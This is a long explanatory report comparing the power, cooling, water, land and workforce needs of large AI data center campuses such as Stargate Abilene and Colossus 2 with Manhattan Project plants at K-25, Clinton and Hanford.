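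### Gas turbines, the grid and diesel

AI companies build their own power plants mainly to save time, whereas the Army built K-25's power station for reliability and variable frequency. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven as requests multiplied, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Ohio's largest utility stopped accepting requests. TVA finished its second line to K-25 in about four months, but it was working for the Army in wartime and had far fewer large customers competing for power.

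Abilene used both grid power and on-site gas generation. A 200 MW substation connecting the site to high-voltage lines was already there when construction began in 2024, and an expansion that year made it large enough to supply most of the power needed by the first two buildings. Crusoe also obtained a permit for a 360 MW gas plant on the site, with about 1.5 times the capacity of K-25's power station. By September 2025, five of the plant's turbines were in place and five more were under construction. A second substation, rated at 1 GW, looked complete in July 2026. Together, the two substations can carry 1.2 GW, enough for the whole campus without the gas plant.

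The ten gas turbines visible at Abilene by late 2025 could power only two or three of the campus's eight buildings. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, once thought gas might power nearly all of the campus, because Crusoe had ordered 29 large turbines with a combined capacity of nearly 1 GW and had not said where they would go. The size of the grid connection also makes that less likely. Cleanview also suggested that gas would come first and the grid later, which fits what happened. It reasoned that training tolerates interruptions better than serving does, so a campus can start training models before its grid connection is finished.

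Several of OpenAI's other Stargate sites may not use the grid at all. Developers plan to run the sites in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, entirely on adjacent gas plants. These sites account for 4.2 GW of the more than 9 GW planned for Stargate. The sites in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio will use the grid.

SpaceXAI depended even more on gas when it built the Colossus sites. Colossus 1 started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. By May 2025, the local utility was supplying it with 150 MW and the company had asked for another 150 MW, according to Cleanview's review of the utility's documents. The combined 300 MW would still be less than the 340 MW that the site's computers can use.

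For Colossus 2, the company bought a former power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, filled it with gas turbines and ran power lines to the campus. Epoch AI suggests the company may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes dozens of temporary turbines and disputes over permits and pollution. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* gives the whole gas plant's capacity as 1.2 GW, about five times that of K-25's power station.

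At the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 also became a customer of TVA, the agency that had powered Clinton. Musk announced a 500-kilovolt connection that would provide almost 1 GW, about three times what TVA's lines could deliver to Clinton (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid for Almost a Gigawatt*). The city of Memphis uses around 2 GW at peak demand. The Nashville Focal confirmed on December 1 that the campus had connected (*Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid*, 2026).

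Colossus 2 has an estimated facility power of 1.74 GW, more than its gas plant can supply alone. The gas plant and the grid connection together could meet that demand and leave more than 400 MW spare. Demand on TVA will rise by up to a gigawatt, but the campus's total consumption may rise by much less if SpaceXAI uses the connection to retire some of its turbines.

New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin get their power from local utilities, according to Measured AI. Hyperion will also use the local grid, which needs new power plants to serve it. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* lists 2.3 GW of gas plants planned with the utility Entergy by 2028.

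Most campuses also have diesel generators for power failures. Plans for one Project Rainier site include 238 of them. Companies cannot easily use diesel as a main supply, because American law sets much stricter permit rules for sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Generators producing a gigawatt could reach that limit in a few hours.

Unlike K-25, an AI campus can agree to cut its load sharply for the 1 to 5 percent of the time when the grid is under most strain, in return for power that the utility could not otherwise offer. Some developers have considered this arrangement.

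### What a national AI project would draw

The campuses belong to competing companies, so none is a close equivalent of the Manhattan Project as a national effort. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates what such an effort would need if the US government pooled the country's AI chips. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo program reached about twice that share. The paper estimates that spending at Apollo's level, which was also close to what Nvidia's sales trend implied, could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. That is about 18 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

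Berg and Ho calculated that the chips for their project would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. Their calculation assumes 40 percent utilization, so the figure is closer to average draw than to capacity. On that basis, the project would use about 1.5 percent of the country's electricity. The Manhattan Project as a whole used about 1.2 percent in August 1945, if Hanford was drawing its planned 100 MW.

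Berg and Ho's 7.4 GW estimate depends heavily on chip efficiency. With the mix of chips now at Colossus 2, their project's equivalent of 27 million H100s would need more than 30 GW of facility power. Stargate's developers can wait for later chips, and Epoch AI expects the Stargate sites to fit the equivalent of 20 million H100s into about 9 GW by 2029. At that efficiency, Berg and Ho's project would need about 12 GW of capacity and would draw between 7 and 10 GW on average. Their estimate is reasonable for the chips of 2028 or 2029, but probably too low for a project finished in 2027.

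Berg and Ho did not expect electricity to stop such a project. Developers already planned to open 8.8 GW of new gas plants in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to direct equipment and electricity to one place, much as the Manhattan Project used its top priority rating to get materials. Delivering so much power to a single site would be harder than dividing it among several.

AI companies may match the Manhattan Project's share of US electricity without a national project. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest individual training runs will draw between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. A run near the bottom of that range would use about as large a share of US electricity today as the Clinton Engineer Works did in August 1945.

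## Heat and cooling

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and so do the pumps, fans and power converters that support them. A campus drawing 1 GW must therefore remove about 1 GW of heat for as long as it runs.

K-25 also turned nearly all its electricity into heat. Its pumps heated the gas by compressing it, and only a tiny fraction of the energy went into separating isotopes. In theory, extracting a kilogram of pure uranium-235 from natural uranium takes about 50,000 joules. At its design load of 193 MW, K-25 would draw that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

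At Hanford the heat came from uranium rather than electricity. Each pile was rated at 250 MWt, which the Manhattan District equated with burning about 850 tons of coal a day. Plutonium production rose with heat output, and each megawatt-day of heat eventually yielded about 0.91 grams. At rated power, the three piles together gave off 750 MWt and made about 680 grams of plutonium a day.

Three AI campuses now each have enough facility power to give off more heat at full capacity than all three piles combined: Colossus 2 with about 1,740 MW, New Carlisle with 1,240 MW and Abilene with 1,180 MW. The averages are closer, because a pile normally ran at or near its rating, while AI data centers average 60 to 80 percent of capacity. At those rates, Abilene would give off between 710 and 940 MW, roughly as much as the three piles, and Colossus 2 between 1,040 and 1,390 MW.

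### From the Columbia to the pile and back

DuPont first chose helium to cool the piles but abandoned it in February 1943, partly because it would have required a heavy pressure-tight enclosure around each pile and large blowers that were hard to obtain quickly. Workers would also have had to purify large volumes of radioactive gas.

Early designs for water cooling recirculated the same water because engineers expected a pile to need a large share of any ordinary river and worried that a leaking fuel slug would contaminate it. They changed the plan because the Columbia was large enough for DuPont to use the water once and return it to the river. According to the Manhattan District, the Columbia's average flow at Hanford was 121,000 cubic feet per second. The three piles together needed 90,000 gallons a minute, or about 200 cubic feet per second, which is a sixth of one percent of that flow.

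Pumps on the riverbank lifted the water into a reservoir beside each pile. The reservoir at the first pile was 500 feet square and held 25 million gallons, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Hanford 100-B Area Model*. Operators kept 15 million gallons of that for emergencies. The water then went to a filter plant, where chemicals made fine particles clump and sink, and beds of coal, sand and gravel caught the rest.

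The cooling water had to be very clean because it flowed through a narrow gap between each uranium slug's aluminum can and the wall of its tube. Even a thin film on the metal would have held heat in and obstructed the flow. Workers added sodium dichromate and sodium silicate to limit film and corrosion, but film still built up in the first pile during its early months. In January 1945 they scoured the tubes by adding diatomaceous earth, a fine abrasive powder, to the water. Tests at Hanford showed that the piles did not need the equipment DuPont had installed to remove dissolved gases and minerals.

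Treated water was stored in four large tanks until pumps forced it through the pile. The pumps worked in pairs, one driven by steam and the other by electricity, so either could keep some water moving if the other failed. If the electricity failed, heavy flywheels would keep the electric pumps turning for the few seconds the steam pumps needed to speed up. Pumping and treating water took nearly 75 percent of the electricity used in the area around a pile, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

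These precautions were necessary because the slugs went on producing heat after a shutdown. The control rods could stop the chain reaction in about two and a half seconds, but the pile would still give off about a fifth of its normal heat, or 50 MW, and that heat declined slowly. Two elevated tanks holding a total of 600,000 gallons could supply the minimum flow by gravity for about ten hours. A computer stops producing heat almost as soon as it loses power, so an AI campus that loses its cooling can protect its chips by shutting them down.

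Water leaving the pile was warm and slightly radioactive. Workers added lime to neutralize it and sent it through a concrete pipe to a retention basin. The basin held about 7.5 million gallons, or just over four hours' flow at 30,000 gallons a minute. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the basins were for cooling the water, but the Manhattan District says they were for letting short-lived radioactivity decay before the water returned to the river. Four hours is long enough for that decay but would not remove much heat from such deep water.

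The Columbia's salmon were a concern from the start. A fish expert helped design the intake screens, whose fine mesh kept young fish out of the pumps. In March 1945 the Army added a laboratory at Hanford to study how the cooling water returned to the river affected fish.

### Checking the water temperature

The temperature of the water leaving a pile follows from a simple formula:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (mass flow × specific heat)

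A flow of 30,000 gallons a minute is about 1,890 kilograms per second, and water absorbs about 4,190 joules per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. At that flow, 250 million watts would heat the water by 32°C (250 million ÷ (1,890 × 4,190)). The river was at about 10°C in late April 1945, so the water would have left at an average of 42°C. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Exploring the Reactor* gives the flow as 27,000 gallons a minute, which would make the rise 35°C and the average outlet temperature 45°C.

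Both results are well below 65°C, the limit that engineers set for the hottest tube. They chose it because the aluminum corroded badly above that temperature and because they wanted a margin below boiling. But a tube at the center of the pile made about twice as much heat as the average tube. With an equal share of the water, it would have warmed the water by 63°C and discharged it at 73°C, above the limit.

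A pile therefore could not run at 250 MWt if every tube had the same flow and the heat was concentrated in the middle. Operators could even out the heat by placing neutron-absorbing slugs among the uranium ones, so that the outer tubes produced more of it. Giving the central tubes more of the water would also have helped.

Another remedy was to chill the water before it entered the pile. Cooling all the incoming water by one degree let a pile produce about 8 MW more heat at the same outlet temperature. The second and third piles, D and F, had refrigeration plants rated at about 15,000 and 10,000 tons. A ton of refrigeration removes heat at about 3.5 kW, so the two plants together could remove 88 MW. From April 20 to October 3, 1945, operators used them to keep the chilled water supplied to the central tubes at about 7°C. Both piles ran at up to 280 MWt for part of that summer.

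By the same formula, 750 MW of heat spread through the Columbia's average flow would have raised the river's temperature by about 0.05°C. In a typical February, when the flow fell to 40,000 cubic feet per second, the rise would have been 0.16°C. Water close to the outfalls was much warmer until it mixed with the rest of the river. The Columbia is exceptionally large, though, and a 1 GW campus that put its heat into a river with a hundredth of its average flow would warm that river by 7°C.

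### K-25's cooling towers and a Google building

K-25 could not safely run water through its process equipment, because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture and forms solids that would have blocked the barriers. Each stage had a cooler that used a special coolant to remove the heat produced by pumping and keep the gas at a constant temperature. The plant held 200,000 gallons of this coolant, which passed its heat to ordinary water.

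That water ran in a separate circuit. Pumps sent it to two cooling towers over concrete tanks, according to the Manhattan District. A cooling tower sprays warm water down through moving air. A little of the water evaporates, cooling the rest, which collects at the bottom and recirculates. The K-27 annex later received its own tower.

The Manhattan District put the capacity of K-25's cooling water plant at 170 million gallons a day, or about 118,000 gallons a minute. This is almost a third more than the flow through Hanford's three piles, although K-25's design load of 193 MW was only about a quarter of their heat. A large flow of cooling water is weak evidence of a large amount of heat because the water may warm only slightly. At K-25 it would have warmed by only 6°C on each trip even if it had absorbed the whole load, compared with 32°C at Hanford.

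One data center building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI cites a permit that gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons a minute, about 22 percent more than K-25's.

Engineers commonly assume that a cooling tower needs a water flow of three gallons a minute for each "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, of heat it removes. This unit is a quarter larger than a ton of refrigeration because the tower must also remove the heat that a chiller adds. At three gallons a minute per ton, a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute can remove about 212 MW of heat. Epoch AI estimated almost the same capacity, 210.5 MW, from the number and size of the fans alone.

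The same rule gives 173 MW for K-25, fairly close to the plant's design load. The rule assumes that water cools by 5.6°C in the tower, and K-25's water would have had to cool by slightly more than that at full load.

These figures are capacities, and the actual heat was probably much lower in both cases. K-25 was most likely drawing about 80 MW in August 1945. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the whole site's IT power at 237 MW across three buildings, or 79 MW each. With a peak PUE of 1.2, one building would give off about 95 MW, less than half of what the seven towers can remove. Some towers may be spares, or the estimate of the building's IT power may be too low.

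K-25's power station probably gave off more heat than the plant it served. A station that burns a pound of coal for each kilowatt-hour turns about 27 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. At its full output of 238 MW, the K-25 station would have released about 630 MW of heat through its chimneys and condensers, the equipment that turns used steam back into water. The station had river-water screens and a concrete tunnel ten feet square leading to its pump house, which suggests that much of this heat went into the river.

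### Water circulated and water lost

The Omaha building's towers can circulate 208 million gallons of water a day, but nearly all of that is the same water going around repeatedly. The site uses up only the water that evaporates and some that operators drain off to keep minerals from building up. Reports about data centers often confuse the amount of water circulated with the amount used up.

Evaporating a kilogram of water at ordinary temperatures takes about 2.45 million joules. A campus that removed 1 GW of heat entirely by evaporation would use 408 kilograms of water per second, or 35 million kilograms (about 9.3 million gallons) per day. Actual evaporation is usually somewhat lower because a cooling tower also loses some heat by warming the air.

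| | Water moved per day (gallons) | Evaporation per day (gallons) |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford's three piles at 750 MWt | 130 million | Very little |
| K-25 at its design load of 193 MW | 170 million | 1.8 million |
| Omaha building with its towers at capacity | 208 million | 2 million |

About one percent of the water evaporates on each trip through a cooling tower. If K-25 gave off only 80 MW of heat, it would have lost about 750,000 gallons a day, similar to the nearly 900,000 gallons that Google's Omaha building would lose at 95 MW.

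Hanford, by contrast, took 130 million gallons of water a day from the Columbia River to cool its piles and returned almost all of it. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 18 times as much heat as warming it by 32°C, so cooling towers would have let Hanford take far less from the river. But the towers would have evaporated about 7 million gallons a day, and they would have sprayed radioactive water into the open air unless a separate circuit carried the heat to them.

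American data centers of all kinds directly used about 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to Epoch AI. That is 48 million gallons a day, and evaporating that much water would remove about 5 GW of heat. American farms used around 2,000 times as much water. But in a dry county, a new campus using 9 million gallons a day could take a large share of the local supply.

### How an AI campus removes its heat

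An AI building moves heat through a series of separate circuits, as K-25 did. The liquid that cools the chips passes their heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per degree of warming as the same volume of air.

The heat then has to leave the building. Epoch AI describes two common methods, both of which use a chiller. Like a refrigerator, a chiller uses electricity to move heat from the building's water to something warmer.

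A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to another circuit of water, which runs to an evaporative cooling tower. An air-cooled chiller instead uses fans to pull outdoor air across hot coils, and the air carries the heat away. Its water never meets the air, so operators can keep reusing it and need to replace only what leaks or what they drain for maintenance.

Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, which stand in rows beside its buildings and have 24 fans each. If the campus instead removed all its heat by evaporating water, it would lose about 11 million gallons a day at full capacity and between 6.6 and 8.8 million at its likely average load. The chillers avoid almost all of that loss. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin uses air-cooled condensers, which also release heat without evaporating water.

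Companies often describe their cooling as a "closed loop", but this does not mean that a site uses little water. The circuit running past the chips can be closed while a separate circuit evaporates water in outdoor cooling towers. Whether any outdoor equipment evaporates water is a better guide to a site's water use.

Saving water this way usually takes more electricity. Air cooling tends to have a higher peak PUE than evaporative cooling, according to Epoch AI. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute's industry survey reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW. For every 1,000 MW of computing, overhead is 90 MW at Google's average and 440 MW at the survey average. Cooling accounts for only part of this gap, since Google also designs its own buildings and power systems.

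An AI campus could in principle discharge its heat into a river, as Hanford did. But warm water can harm fish and other wildlife, and the Clean Water Act now regulates such discharges in the United States. Few rivers are large enough to absorb a gigawatt of heat without warming much.

A campus with its own gas plant also produces heat at the turbines. The turbines supplying Colossus 2 would release about 2 GW of waste heat at their full output of 1.2 GW if they turn about 37 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, which is typical for such machines. That heat leaves through the exhaust stacks in Mississippi, so the cooling equipment in Memphis does not have to handle it.

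### Equipment that has to stand outdoors

All of these methods need equipment outside the main building, although what it looks like depends on where the heat goes.

| Facility | Heat | Where the heat goes | Main outdoor equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's three piles | 750 MWt | Columbia River | River pumps, reservoirs, retention basins |
| K-25 | 193 MW by design | Air, mostly by evaporation | Two cooling towers |
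| One Google building in Omaha | About 95 MW | Air, mostly by evaporation | Seven cooling towers |
| Stargate Abilene | About 1,180 MW at capacity | Air | Rows of air-cooled chillers |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | About 440 MW at capacity | Air | Air-cooled condensers |

Hanford's cooling equipment was spread along the water's route. The pumps had to be at the river, and the open basins covered acres, but the piles did not need rows of machines around them to release their heat. K-25's cooling towers could stand apart from the main building because pipes brought the water to them.

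Air-cooled campuses need a lot of outdoor machinery because air carries so little heat. If the air warms by 10°C in the chillers, removing 1 GW takes about 83,000 cubic meters of air per second, which by volume is 24 times the flow of the Columbia River at Hanford. The fans need open space on every side to draw in cool air and avoid pulling their own hot exhaust back in. Companies therefore put them on the roof or in long rows beside the building, where counting them from above gives a rough estimate of the site's power.

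Amazon's standard data center is an exception. One building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, and the equipment that releases its heat is hard to see from above. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

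## Land and buildings

The wartime plants took up far more land than AI campuses do but used less power. The Army controlled about 59,000 acres at Clinton and 428,000 at Hanford. Stargate Abilene covers 875 acres and can draw more than twice as much electricity as Clinton could.

Factories occupied very little of the Army's land. At Clinton, K-25's 44-acre main building stood in a 5,000-acre plant area, which was less than a tenth of the reservation.

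Army appraisers first considered about 80,000 acres for the Clinton reservation and cut this to 56,200 in September 1942, according to the Manhattan District. In August 1944 the Army authorized about 2,800 more for security, bringing the total to about 59,000, the figure Atomic Archive gives. The Manhattan District's summary puts it at about 58,000. Smaller purchases for roads, a railroad spur and two river islands added a few hundred acres.

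The best figure for the wartime Hanford site is 428,204 acres, or 669 square miles, the total the Manhattan District gave after the planning changes of early 1943. Published totals range from about 600 to over 700 square miles, the higher figure coming from the National Park Service's *People of Hanford*. The Army's plans varied more. Its first appraisal, on January 21, 1943, covered about 1,290 square miles, and a second two days later covered 670. *Hanford Takes Shape* reports that in February Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge at Hanford, had orders to buy half a million acres (about 780 square miles). By May the plan was down to 436,000 acres, or 681 square miles, according to the Office of the Chief of Engineers' *Basic Data on Hanford Engineer Works* (1943).

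The Army set out to buy about 127,000 acres of this land and lease 189,000, at an average rent of about 11 cents an acre per year. The government already owned 71,000 acres, and the owners of the other 41,000 could stay if they accepted restrictions on how they used the land. Without those 41,000 acres, the site covers about 606 square miles, which may explain the lowest published figure, although the present-day Hanford site is also close to that size.

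Hanford's closest equivalent to the K-25 plant area was its manufacturing site. Planners wanted it to measure about 12 by 16 miles, or roughly 123,000 acres. The graphite in each of its three piles stood 36 feet high on a base of about 1,000 square feet, so without their shielding all three would have fitted on a tenth of an acre.

### The size of K-25

Accounts of K-25's main building disagree about its dimensions, mostly because they measure different things. The building was U-shaped, and Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's *Inside K-25* (2013), gives each arm as 2,450 feet long and 400 feet wide. Two such arms cover 45 acres, close to the 43 or 44 in most accounts. End to end they would stretch 4,900 feet, just under a mile, so the Atomic Heritage Foundation can reasonably call the plant "mile-long".

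The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* instead gives half a mile by 1,000 feet, the sides of a rectangle drawn around the whole U, including the open ground between the arms. Its area is about 61 acres, which probably explains why the Manhattan District wrote that the buildings "encompassed" 60 acres. The National Park Service gives the width as 1,000 yards, almost certainly a mistake for feet, because a rectangle that wide would cover 182 acres.

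K-25's footprint of 44 acres is much safer to use in comparisons than its published floor areas. The K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* describes a building of two million square feet, and the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Oak Ridge K-25 Building Site, Tennessee* gives 1.64 million. The footprint is 1.9 million square feet, so the first figure is about the area of one level and the second is too small even for that. The building had four stories, which would total 7.7 million square feet if each covered the full footprint. Norris describes the floor space as approaching that of the Pentagon, which has about 6.5 million square feet, so K-25's total was probably several million.

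The equipment at K-25 had to stand on one level floor, but the ground at the site rose and fell by as much as 45 feet, so builders moved nearly 2.8 million cubic yards of earth. They spread the fill in six-inch layers, adjusted its moisture and compacted it with rollers, a method that engineers had previously used mainly for dams and airfields.

### Why Hanford needed 670 square miles

The Army first planned to build the plutonium plant at Clinton. Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research in Chicago, had considered the Indiana dunes beside Lake Michigan but found them too small and exposed. By late 1942 DuPont was worried about the dangers of making plutonium on a large scale, and Groves did not want it made next to the uranium plants. Knoxville was also uncomfortably close, and Clinton did not have enough power for another large plant, according to the Department of Energy's *The Selection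 of Hanford, WA*.

On December 14, 1942, Compton and other scientists met Army and DuPont officials to set the requirements for a new site. The scientists worried more about the chemical separation plants, which could accidentally release radioactive material, than about the piles. They asked for four miles of clear land around each separation plant. The laboratories had to be at least eight miles away, and the nearest town, railroad or highway at least ten miles away. This made an exclusion area of about 225 square miles. They also wanted a six-mile-wide strip around that area where nobody could live.

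These distances account for almost all of Hanford's size. A circle of 225 square miles has a radius of about 8.5 miles. Adding the six-mile strip increases the radius to 14.5 miles and the area to about 657 square miles, close to the 670 the Army chose. The reservation's size depended on how far radioactivity might spread, and depended little on the size of the buildings or the power they used.

Even 670 square miles might not have been enough. Early in 1943, discussions with the Chicago scientists suggested that in some weather a sudden release could be dangerous 40 miles away. A circle with that radius covers about 5,000 square miles. The Army did not try to control that much land, so it helped that few people lived near Hanford. The Manhattan District also lists a requirement that no town of more than 1,000 people be within 20 miles of the manufacturing site.

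DuPont also used the land to space out the parts of the plant. Compton saw little need to isolate the piles in case of an accident, but suggested putting them at least a mile apart to make sabotage harder. DuPont built the piles about six miles apart along the river and put the separation plants nearly ten miles to the south. With this spacing, an accident in one area would not stop work in the others.

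Clinton's planners chose a site for K-25 that had natural ridges for protection and was far enough from the other plants that an air raid would be less likely to damage them all. Some of the reservation served only to keep outsiders at a distance. The 2,800 acres authorized for security in 1944 were more than three times the area of the Abilene campus. Both reservations also needed room for housing because neither had a large enough town nearby.

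### The people who had to leave

The Army wanted land that was cheap, thinly populated and of little use for anything else. About 88 percent of the Hanford site was poor grazing land, where it took 120 acres to feed five sheep for a year. The rest was mostly farmland, including irrigated farms near the rivers that grew peaches, cherries, grapes, mint and asparagus.

A federal court gave the Army possession of the central area on February 23, 1943, and residents received official letters on March 6. Most had 30 days to leave, according to Schroeder's *Displacement at Hanford*. The Army let some farmers near the edge stay for the harvest, but in July it expelled the remaining owners from the land it was buying. Prisoners picked much of the fruit the farmers left behind. Workers dug up the graves at White Bluffs, one of the three towns on the site, and reburied the bodies in Prosser.

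The Manhattan District estimated that about 1,500 people lived on the site, roughly 500 of them in the towns. Schroeder puts the number displaced at about 2,000. The three towns had 1,211 residents between them in 1940, more than twice the Army's 1943 estimate for the towns. Some residents may have left by then, since Army officials found many abandoned business buildings in the town of Hanford. The Army may also have undercounted.

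Many owners sued for more money, and courts often doubled what they received. There were still 237 unsettled cases at the end of 1946. The Wanapum people, who had lived in the valley for thousands of years, lost access to it. The Army gave them permission to fish near White Bluffs in 1943 and withdrew it two years later. It also barred the Yakama, Umatilla and Nez Perce, according to the National Park Service.

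Landowners at Clinton had similar complaints. The Army filed for possession on October 6, 1942, and asked the first owners to leave by November 15. In the first trial over compensation, a jury awarded $22,000 for a property that the Army had valued at $15,000.

### Land at the AI campuses

Epoch AI measured three AI campuses on free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Builders usually clear the ground before building, and the edge of the cleared area is easy to see from above. The researchers traced this edge by hand with the measuring tool in an online image browser. They used earlier images to identify the land cleared just before construction, and checked the results against blueprints, photographs and company reports.

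| Campus | Main buildings | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 0.07 sq km (18 acres) | 0.39 sq km (96 acres) |
| Stargate Abilene | 0.36 sq km (89 acres) | 3.5 sq km (875 acres) |
| Hyperion | Not known | 11 sq km (2,700 acres) |

Each of Abilene's eight buildings covers about 11 acres, a quarter as much as K-25's main building. Together they cover twice as much as that building, but only a tenth of the campus. The rest of the campus includes the chillers, substations and gas plant. The main building at Colossus 1 takes up nearly a fifth of the site.

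Epoch AI's outlines include substations next to a campus but leave out power plants farther away. A campus that gets its electricity from elsewhere therefore looks smaller than one with its own gas plant.

The outlines also do not follow property lines exactly, which may be why Epoch AI's figure for Hyperion is larger than the 2,250 acres usually given for the original site. A construction company working there describes the site as five miles by one, but Epoch AI measured 4.2 square miles because a piece is missing from the western edge. Including the adjacent land Meta has since bought, the site's stated area is about 3,650 acres. That is still smaller than the K-25 plant area, although Hyperion may eventually need about 6 GW.

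### Power per square kilometer

Each site's power capacity per unit of land shows how differently the Army and the AI companies used land. The figures below use nominal supply for Clinton, design load for K-25 and facility power for the campuses.

| Area | Land (sq km) | Power capacity (MW) | MW per sq km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton reservation | 239 | 550 | 2.3 |
| K-25 plant area | 20 | 193 | 9.5 |
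| Stargate Abilene | 3.5 | 1,180 | 340 |
| Colossus 1 | 0.39 | 480 | 1,200 |

Abilene has nearly 150 times as much power per square kilometer as Clinton, and Colossus 1 has more than 500 times as much. The gap in average draw is somewhat wider. Clinton averaged 269 MW in its busiest month, or 1.1 MW per square kilometer, and Abilene would average between 200 and 270 MW per square kilometer at its likely load.

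Most of this difference is due to empty land. At its design load, K-25 used about 1,080 MW per square kilometer of main building, compared with 3,300 at Abilene and 6,600 at Colossus 1. Abilene's buildings are only about three times as power-dense as K-25's main building. They also cover a tenth of their site, nearly 12 times the share of the K-25 plant area that its main building covered, which was less than a hundredth. Multiplying these two ratios gives the 35-fold gap between Abilene and the K-25 area. The rest of the gap between Abilene and Clinton comes from the town, the security land and the distances between plants.

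K-25 probably drew about 80 MW in August 1945, or about 450 MW per square kilometer of its main building. That is a seventh of Abilene's capacity per square kilometer of building.

Hanford combined very dense equipment with an almost empty site. Each pile occupied about 1,000 square feet of floor and gave off 250 MW of heat, roughly 400 times as much per square foot as the main building at Colossus 1. The three piles together produced only 0.4 MW of heat per square kilometer of the whole reservation.

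An AI campus does not need miles of empty land around it, because an accident there cannot spread radioactivity. Its workers can live in existing towns. Keeping the chips close together also helps, because they constantly exchange data when they train a model. Noise, air pollution and water use can still affect the neighbors, but so far these have not led developers to buy land on anything like Hanford's scale.

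### AI campuses on former atomic land

The federal government still owns large nuclear sites, and the Department of Energy is now offering parts of them to AI developers. In October 2025 it promoted two locations at Oak Ridge, citing the area's nuclear industry, infrastructure and expertise. By late August 2026 the department had turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky. It was not accepting the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

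The Kentucky site is Paducah, one of the two postwar gaseous diffusion plants. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a $100 billion data center complex there, with its own gas-fired power plant and battery storage, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. In March the department had announced a similar project at the other postwar plant, Portsmouth in Ohio.

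Plans were less advanced at Savannah River in South Carolina, where the government made plutonium and tritium for Cold War weapons. In July 2026 the department's nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases. The plan includes 2 GW of dedicated on-site generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

The old sites probably attract developers mainly because each offers a large piece of industrial land with a single owner. A 2 GW campus built as densely as Abilene would need about 6 square kilometers, or a fortieth of the wartime Clinton reservation. The old plants' grid connections may help, since the postwar diffusion plants needed gigawatts, but new power stations are planned at both Paducah and Savannah River. At Paducah and Portsmouth, the government is still decontaminating and dismantling the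 old plants, a problem developers would not face on farmland.

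## Workers who built the plants and workers who ran them

The wartime plants used much less power than a large AI campus, but each needed tens of thousands of people to build and run it.

Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to Army personnel records cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Nearly all of these people worked at Oak Ridge or Hanford. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand at most.

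Published figures for the individual plants often disagree. Some count builders, some count operators, and some count everyone who lived at the site.

### How many people built Hanford

Hanford's construction payroll peaked at 45,090 on June 21, 1944, according to the Manhattan District (1946). The larger figures in some accounts are for the construction camp's population. The Hanford Site's *Understand the Past* describes a workforce of 51,000, but the Manhattan District gives 51,000 as the number of people the camp had to house. About 39,000 lived in barracks and huts and 11,700 in trailer camps. Many trailers held families, so the total includes children and other people who did not work on the plant. Accounts that give 50,000 are probably rounding the same number.

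The average construction force was much smaller, at about 22,000, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Hanford B Reactor*. The Army's records of hours worked support this. Builders worked 126 million hours between March 1943 and March 1945, and for most of that time the standard week was 54 hours. Over 106 weeks, that is enough work for about 22,000 people.

Recruiters interviewed 262,040 people for Hanford and hired 94,307 of them, or 36 percent, at an average cost of about $52 each. By July 1944 recruiters were working in every region of the country. Hanford still had fewer workers than it needed for the first two-thirds of the construction period.

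The Army and DuPont tried many ways to relieve the labor shortage. In September 1943 they lengthened the working week from 48 hours to 54. Two months later they began refunding the rail fare of any recruit who worked four months with good attendance, and they paid the fare home after another three months. Pipe fitters remained so scarce that the Army released trained plumbers from military service, and 198 of them worked at Hanford for civilian wages. Unions let boilermakers and machinists do pipe fitting, which they normally reserved for their own members. The Manhattan District doubted that DuPont could have finished on time without these concessions. Only 15,060 hours were lost to strikes and other stoppages, about a hundredth of one percent of the total.

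### How turnover multiplied the numbers

Hanford hired more than twice as many people as it ever employed at once because so many of them left. Wellerstein gives an average monthly turnover of 20 percent for its construction force. The number of departures over the whole job should therefore be roughly:

departures = average force × monthly turnover × number of months

With an average force of 22,000 over 24 months, this gives about 106,000 departures. Everyone who joined the construction force eventually left it, so the number of people hired should be about the same. The recruiters' total of 94,307 is 11 percent lower, perhaps because it omits people who applied at the site without meeting a recruiter. The recruiters' total implies that the average worker stayed between five and six months.

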